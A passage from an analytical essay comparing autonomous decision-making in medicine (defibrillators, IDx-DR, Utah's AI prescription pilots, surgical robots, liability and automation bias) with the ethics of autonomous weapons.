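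| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 4.3% |

Most of the unnecessary treatments were pacing rather than shocks. The difference in deaths between the delayed and conventional settings could have been due to chance, but the high-rate setting clearly led to fewer deaths than the conventional one. Many fast rhythms stop without treatment, so a device that waits treats fewer of them.

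Waiting can also harm patients. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices responded only to heart rates above 220 beats a minute. About 2 per cent a year received unnecessary treatment. Another 1.9 per cent had symptoms from slower rhythms that the devices did not respond to, though the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting.

*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that, with modern settings, about 7 per cent of patients receive an unnecessary shock within four years. It proposes a phone app that would let patients confirm whether they need treatment. That would put a human back into some of the decisions, but the device would still have to act alone when the patient was unconscious.

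### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices anything wrong, and can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks for this damage without a doctor reading the images. It was the first AI system that the agency had allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

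The company tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared the software's results with theirs. Before the trial they had set minimum scores, much like the tolerance level for error that Simpson and Müller want for weapons. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the software passed on both:

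- **Sensitivity**, the share of people with more than mild disease whom it identified, was 87.2 per cent, against a minimum of 85.
- **Specificity**, the share of people without it whom it cleared, was 90.7 per cent, against a minimum of 82.5.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 have more than mild disease. The software refers 87 of them, along with about 84 people who don't need a referral. The unnecessary referrals take time and money, but a specialist examines those patients before anyone treats them. The 13 people it misses are worse off because they may wait a year for another test. The software did better on the most urgent cases, identifying 97.6 per cent of people who needed to see a specialist immediately.

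In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had found only 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison doesn't prove that the software is better than a specialist. But many people with diabetes don't see a specialist every year, and for them the alternative to the software may be no examination.

The software also needs a usable photograph. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software's results with ophthalmologists' examinations and found that accuracy fell when the analysis included patients with missing or unreadable images. A clinic that treats a missing result as a negative one would send some of these patients home with untreated disease.

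IDx-DR's maker agreed to accept liability for its performance, instead of leaving it with the clinic. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". It makes sense because a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph has no way to catch the software's mistake. The clinic would still be responsible for its own failures, such as losing a referral.

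### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether software can prescribe medicine. The state signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025 and announced the project the following January. Patients prove their identity, photograph an old label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The software also checks a pharmacy database, then decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs, from vitamin C to the blood thinner apixaban, and excludes controlled substances.

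A newer project goes further by letting software write a first prescription. Nolla Health's app scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses among eight creams and gels. It began serving patients on 5 October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Both projects are designed to remove doctors in stages:

| Doctor's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
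|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Checks each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Checks a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Doctors were still approving every Doctronic renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The software had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other cases it called for more information, such as a laboratory test, and doctors thought it too cautious in 31 per cent of them. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, doctors would reject about 65 renewals that the software recommended and consider it too cautious in about 87 other cases.

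According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can move to the next stage only if it reaches 95 per cent agreement with its doctors and misses no case that required immediate referral to a doctor. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of the agreement threshold, although its medicines are generally riskier than acne cream. But agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, since the doctor may be wrong or may agree because the software has already suggested an answer.

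About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious harm, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its software and the doctors disagreed, and reported none that it rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found ways to exploit the system, though the state thought its safeguards would protect typical users. This record is weak evidence of how safe the software would be alone, because doctors had approved every renewal.

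In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the project. Alan Smith, who heads the board, said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state refused, partly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That answered the board's worry about the first stage but not the later ones, when patients may receive medicine before any doctor has looked at the case.

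### Robots that operate

With most surgical robots, a surgeon moves the instruments from a console. Some orthopaedic robots cut bone by themselves, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has approved for that patient.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have gone further with animals. In 2022 Hamed Saeidi, Axel Krieger and colleagues reported that their robot had sewn together the cut ends of the bowel in four live pigs. The software proposed plans for placing the stitches, and a person chose among them. In 2025 Ji Woong Kim, Krieger and colleagues described a robot that had learned from recordings of surgeons at work. It clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders taken from dead pigs, without a person correcting it, though it was slower than a surgeon.

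Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Organs from dead pigs also don't bleed or move with breathing. The experiment shows that a robot can perform part of an operation without human help, but not that it could safely do so in a living patient.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose Doctronic's software renews apixaban for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail. The drug builds up in her blood, and she has a serious bleed. She didn't mention her kidneys because nobody had told her about a recent test result. The software relies on her answers and pharmacy data, which might not reveal the problem. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to require access to a patient's existing health record as a condition of the project.

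A state can take away the licence of a doctor who renews a prescription carelessly. Utah has agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against Doctronic, whose AI software renews prescriptions, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The agreement also protects a clinician whose name is on the prescription but who relies on the software and never deals with the patient. The state can end the agreement at any time, which would stop the software much as losing a licence stops a doctor. A pharmacist who sees a clinician's name may reasonably assume that the clinician made the decision, so Doctronic has to label its renewals as coming from an AI.

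The woman can still sue. Utah's agreements do not shield the companies from liability or change the professional standard of care, according to Holland & Knight. In a malpractice case, she would normally have to show that her treatment fell below that standard and caused the bleed. It is less clear how a court should apply a standard written for doctors when no doctor made the decision. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The insurance makes her more likely to be paid if she wins, without making her case easier to prove.

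Consent gives patients some control before a machine acts. Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and they can ask for a human doctor at any point. Someone with a defibrillator agrees to the operation knowing that the device will act alone, and can later ask a doctor to turn the shocks off, as some dying patients do. But consent to a known risk does not excuse negligence, and patients who can't afford a doctor or would have to wait weeks to see one don't have much of a choice.

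The FDA authorises medical devices for a stated use. It authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, so a doctor who used it to rule out other eye diseases would be going beyond the evidence. Whether Doctronic needs the agency's permission is still in dispute. The company considers its software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought FDA approval.

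Approval can also make it harder for patients to sue. Product liability law lets people sue the maker of a defective product, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court blocked many such claims when a device had passed the FDA's strictest review. Implantable defibrillators go through that review, so a patient injured by a badly designed one may have to show that the maker broke a federal rule. European law is making claims easier. A directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026 expressly treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

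Regulators also depend on manufacturers to report failures. In 2002 the American company Guidant learned that one of its defibrillators could short-circuit. It corrected the design but did not tell doctors about the flaw in the older devices. Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student who had one of these devices, died in 2005 when it failed. Guidant later pleaded guilty to withholding safety information from the FDA and paid more than $296 million.

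A recall can stop sales of a medical device without removing the danger to people who already have it. When Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wires in 2007 because they could fracture, about 268,000 patients worldwide had received one. Removing a wire from the heart can be fatal, so doctors left most in place and watched for signs of a break. Engineers can correct faulty prescribing software much faster, but patients may already have taken medicine it prescribed in error.

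### The doctor who follows the machine, or doesn't

These arrangements work worst when a doctor and a machine share a decision. If the doctor follows bad advice, the maker can say he should have used his own judgement. If he rejects good advice, the patient's lawyer can show the jury what the machine recommended. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that American malpractice law encourages doctors to follow AI only when it recommends standard care. A doctor who responded to that incentive would sometimes withhold a better treatment to protect himself.

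In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked Americans to act as jurors in a case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. Neither result depends on how carefully the radiologist had looked at the scan. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept a machine's warning even when she thinks it is wrong.

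Doctors often defer without any lawyer in the room. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
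| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right after a wrong suggestion. The experiment probably exaggerates how often this would harm patients, since a hospital would not buy software that was wrong as often as these suggestions were. But it shows that having a specialist check the software is a weak safeguard against the errors that better software would still make.

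Help from a machine may also erode skill. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. After it was introduced, the rate was 22.4 per cent when they worked without it. The doctors may have come to rely on the software to point the growths out. But the study was not randomised, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in about 25 per cent of colonoscopies, still below the earlier rate.

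If a machine is accurate enough, adding a doctor may make the decision worse. In a 2024 experiment, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model, had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors apparently rejected or failed to draw out much of the useful information the model could produce. But other doctors had already examined the patients and decided which facts to write down, so the experiment did not test whether the model could replace a doctor in a clinic.

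Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern the same year when they combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better, presumably because people could not tell when to trust the AI.

A hospital can avoid some of this by dividing the work instead of having a doctor second-guess every result. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for its risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every image, and a second read those with the highest scores, so the software determined how much human attention each one received. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported that this method found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists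 and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, without a significant increase in false alarms.

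## Whether the reasons for delegating in care and medicine apply to war

In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, published in *Science*, Noel Sharkey (2008) discussed robots that look after children and old people alongside robots that kill. He traced the problems with both to people buying robots faster than anyone was writing rules for their use, after prices fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2006. No law limited how long a parent could leave a child with a robot, apart from general rules on negligence that no court had yet applied to robot carers. Sharkey feared that "the industry and busy parents" would settle such questions before the public had discussed them.

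But he also wrote that military robots raise "a different set of ethical issues". He worried about care robots partly because they might work well. If a robot kept a child physically safe, parents might leave the child alone with it for days, and nobody knew what that would do to the child. He expected armed robots to fail, arguing that no computer could tell fighters from civilians at close quarters, partly because nobody had defined a civilian precisely enough for a programmer to use. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, for example, defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

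### The parity argument

A defender of autonomous weapons can ask why anyone who trusts a defibrillator should object to a drone that makes its own decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine may make a life-or-death decision in a clinic if it makes fewer harmful mistakes than the person who would otherwise decide.
2. The lower rate of mistakes is the whole reason why it may do so.
3. A machine could make fewer harmful mistakes than soldiers when deciding whom to attack.
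4. A machine may therefore make that decision too.

Nobody has shown that the third premise is true. Even if it is, the argument still depends on the second premise. If people accept machines in clinics partly for reasons that don't apply in war, the conclusion does not follow.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes a similar argument about driverless cars. He points out that cars, like autonomous weapons, can malfunction, be hacked, misread their surroundings and kill someone when nobody is clearly to blame. Philosophers mostly try to solve these problems for cars but treat them as grounds for banning weapons. He thinks people should accept both technologies or reject both unless someone finds a morally relevant difference between them.

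### Consent and whom the machine serves

A patient with an implanted defibrillator has agreed to let it act alone, but an enemy rifleman hasn't agreed to let a drone decide whether to shoot him. Medical treatment doesn't always require consent, though. When someone collapses in a railway station, a passer-by can attach a public defibrillator to his chest. The device analyses his heart rhythm and determines whether to give a shock, and fully automatic models give it without anyone pressing a button. The unconscious man cannot consent, but people reasonably assume that he would, because the shock is for his own good.

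People also impose risks on each other without consent. Simpson and Müller raise this objection to their own defence of autonomous weapons by imagining the world of *The Wind in the Willows*, where only toads drive cars and rats, badgers and moles always walk. The walkers face a new danger, gain nothing from it and never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller reply that civilians in a war zone, unlike the walkers, already face a danger that a better machine would reduce. If testing shows that it would, the lack of consent is a much weaker objection on the civilians' behalf.

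Greater accuracy doesn't help the rifleman a drone targets, since it makes the drone more likely to kill him. Skerker and colleagues think soldiers accept the risk of being killed, but only by other people. Even if they are wrong, testing can't remove the difference in principle between a drone that kills the rifleman for other people's benefit and a defibrillator that gives a patient a painful shock for the patient's own benefit.

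Carers sometimes act against a patient too. Suppose a man with dementia starts hitting another resident, and a robot grips his wrists. Like the drone, it is using force on someone who has not consented, to protect someone else. If the second premise were true, a care home could let the robot decide when to restrain people as soon as it made fewer mistakes than the nurses. Few families would agree to that, because they would want a person to judge whether he was dangerous or only frightened. The law also requires procedures for restricting a patient's liberty that it does not require for bringing him a vitamin pill. It might be reasonable to let the robot hold him for the few seconds before a nurse arrives, but the nurse can then let him go, whereas nobody can reverse a killing.

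The second premise therefore fails even within elder care. People reasonably ask for more than accuracy when a machine uses force against someone, though accuracy may be enough when it helps that person.

### When the machine works and someone dies

Suppose a diagnostic program and a drone each make 1,000 decisions, ten of them wrong. The program harms at most ten patients. If each of the drone's decisions is to kill one person, it kills 1,000 people, ten of them by mistake. The error rate therefore accounts for all the harm the program does but only 1% of the deaths the drone causes.

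Dombrovszki would reply that the other 990 were legitimate targets, so only the accidental deaths of noncombatants should count. That is reasonable if the army was right to kill the 990, which depends on the war as well as the weapon. A more accurate eye test helps patients whoever owns it. But if an invading army gets a drone that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the drone may spare civilians while killing more of the people defending their country.

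Dombrovszki answers that anyone writing ethical rules has to assume that others will follow them. He adds that a ban on autonomous weapons could also be broken, as the ban on sarin has been. This is a fair defence of writing rules for armies that fight justly. But accuracy still has a different value in war than in care and medicine, because in war it helps the attacker whether or not the attack is justified.

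Weapons, unlike machines in care and medicine, are used to kill on purpose. This is a difference of principle, and it means that a low error rate cannot justify a killing by itself, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It does not mean that a human must choose the victim, because a sniper also kills on purpose. Critics of autonomous weapons need a further argument, such as the claim that only someone who understands what a death means should decide to cause it.

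A gun that fires only at incoming missiles is more like a defibrillator than like the drone. When it works, it destroys an object and saves the crew, and the main moral question is how often it makes mistakes. Sparrow opposes machines that choose people to kill, but he thinks the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. The gun could still shoot down a friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, but better testing and keeping friendly aircraft away can reduce that danger.

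### An opponent who tries to fool it

Enemy soldiers have strong reasons to learn what a drone's software looks for and to imitate whatever it spares. Medical machines seldom face this kind of deception. A failing heart cannot deliberately mislead a monitor, and although patients sometimes deceive machines, for example by hiding an illness to get a prescription, they seldom do it to make the machine harm somebody else.

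Dombrovszki accepts that camouflage and mimicry are common in war but argues that they do not make it harder to tell combatants from civilians, because everyone has an interest in keeping that distinction clear. Civilians usually do, but a guerrilla who fights without a uniform benefits from blurring it. Dombrovszki also expects autonomous weapons to operate only in militarised zones, where a hacked or faulty one would probably harm only combatants. That seems much too optimistic, because short-range drones have killed hundreds of civilians near the front in Ukraine.

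He is more convincing about how hard it is to drive in a city. A car has to understand a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the rules and avoid pedestrians who step out where they shouldn't. But hardly any of these people want the car to crash, so driving and war differ in how much deception the software faces. Testers can narrow this difference by hiring people to fool the software, but they cannot remove it, because the enemy will keep inventing tricks after the trials end.

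### Counting mistakes and correcting them

By 2014, Google's driverless cars had reportedly covered 700,000 miles of public road without an accident. Purves and colleagues cited an estimate that a human driver would have had about 2.5 accidents over that distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had about an 8 per cent chance of such a record, so it was encouraging but not conclusive. More driving could settle whether the cars were safer, because police and insurers record crashes whether a person or a computer is driving.

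Simpson and Müller note that regulators license a drug as a type, for everyone who may take it, and argue that governments should regulate autonomous weapons too. To check whether a weapon's record in battle justified its licence, a regulator would have to know what it had attacked, and armies have little reason to disclose this. The people best placed to report a mistake may be dead or living under the enemy's control. A clinic that discovers a fault in its eye-testing software can at least call patients back for another examination.

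Trials on recorded video and independent investigations could narrow this gap, so the difference is a practical one, but it will probably last until the fighting ends.

### Whether it is safe to wait

The case for letting a medical machine act alone is strongest when nobody has time to intervene, as in ventricular fibrillation. The same reasoning supports automatic guns that shoot down missiles. It usually doesn't apply to a drone following a truck, because the drone can request instructions from its operator or return to base, much as a care robot can call a nurse.

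People can also die when a robot holds fire, for example when jamming cuts off a robot that is protecting soldiers from its human operator. A defibrillator's designers face a simpler choice, because an unnecessary shock and a missed one endanger the same patient. A commander has to weigh danger to one group against danger to another.

In both medicine and war, whether it is safe to wait for a human decision depends on the situation. Testing and law cannot give people more time to respond to a missile, but commanders can keep autonomous weapons out of missions in which a person has time to decide.

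### Who can go to court

A patient injured by a medical machine can often sue, while families in a war zone usually have no practical way to bring a claim against a foreign government. This is a legal difference that states could change by adopting something like Crootof's war torts.

Dombrovszki sees a double standard here too. When a driverless car kills someone, it may be unclear whether the owner or the manufacturer is responsible, yet scholars seem hopeful of finding a solution. He is right that the philosophical problem is much the same in war. But a car's owner usually has to carry insurance, and the victim's family can normally go to court in their own country. Until victims in war have something similar, it is reasonable to worry more about the problem there.

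He also describes a problem that better courts would not solve. An arms manufacturer might buy software written for driverless cars and install it in an infantry fighting vehicle. The programmers may never learn how their code was used, so it would be unfair to blame them for the deaths it caused.

### Does the objection also condemn driverless cars?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser realised that their objection to autonomous weapons, which is that machines cannot act for the right reasons, might also count against driverless cars. A car that cannot stop in time may have to either hit a cyclist or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger, and it would not be acting for moral reasons in either case.

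They answered that people build cars to make travel safer, and that a car will rarely face a lethal choice, whereas a weapon makes such choices in normal use. Dombrovszki replies that if only accidental deaths of noncombatants count, the difference in frequency is slight. But this misses their objection, which covers combatants as well as noncombatants. Even a drone that attacks only lawful targets makes each decision without the right reasons. He has a better point when he complains that they do not specify how many lethal decisions are too many.

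Dombrovszki argues that an army's purpose in using autonomous weapons may be to protect civilians and bring peace sooner. Those may well be the aims of the war, but the weapon contributes to them by killing people, whereas a car can do its job perfectly without ever hitting anyone. He adds that it may be enough for the commander to have the right intention, since commanders are responsible for what their soldiers do. This reply is stronger, particularly for present weapons, which have no goals of their own.

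Purves and colleagues accepted that their argument might rule out driverless cars. If machines could make serious moral decisions, they wrote, "We ought to meet a high bar before deploying artificial intelligences of any kind," and they thought it plausible that no autonomous system could meet it. A defibrillator has no moral reasons for what it does either, but it takes no moral judgement to see that a fibrillating heart needs a shock. Much the same is true of keeping a car in its lane. Purves and colleagues expected driverless cars to be safer because they would make fewer factual mistakes and react faster, not because they would have better moral judgement. Moral judgement matters much more when a machine has to decide whether to kill a man digging beside a road at night.

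### Which arguments hold where

The parity argument is strongest for well-tested machines that either help the person they act on or attack only objects. It does not justify letting a machine choose people to kill, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers.

| Argument | Elder care | Medicine | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For:** the machine makes fewer mistakes | Good reason for simple help, not enough for restraint | Good reason where trials support it | Unproven for attacks on people, and not enough by itself |
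| **For:** nobody can act in time | Seldom, because the robot can usually call someone | Yes, in ventricular fibrillation | Yes, against incoming missiles; seldom against a truck |
| **For:** too few people are available | Yes, if managers don't use robots as an excuse to cut staff | Yes, where the alternative is no examination | Weak, because a shortage of operators does not justify an attack |
| **For:** it protects workers | Yes, for heavy lifting | Rarely the main reason | Yes, but remote control already provides most of the protection |
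| **Against:** the person has not consented | Holds for restraint | Weak in an emergency | Holds for enemy soldiers; weaker for civilians if the machine makes them safer |
| **Against:** someone may deceive the machine | Minor | Holds for some prescriptions | Holds strongly |
| **Against:** nobody can measure its mistakes | Homes could keep better records | Trials and follow-up largely answer it | Holds while armies keep their records secret |
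| **Against:** victims have no remedy | Partly, since neglect is hard to prove | Partly, since some patients cannot sue successfully | Holds until states change the law |
| **Against:** the machine lacks moral judgement | Holds for restraint | Weak when the decision is technical | Holds for choosing human targets, not for shooting down missiles |
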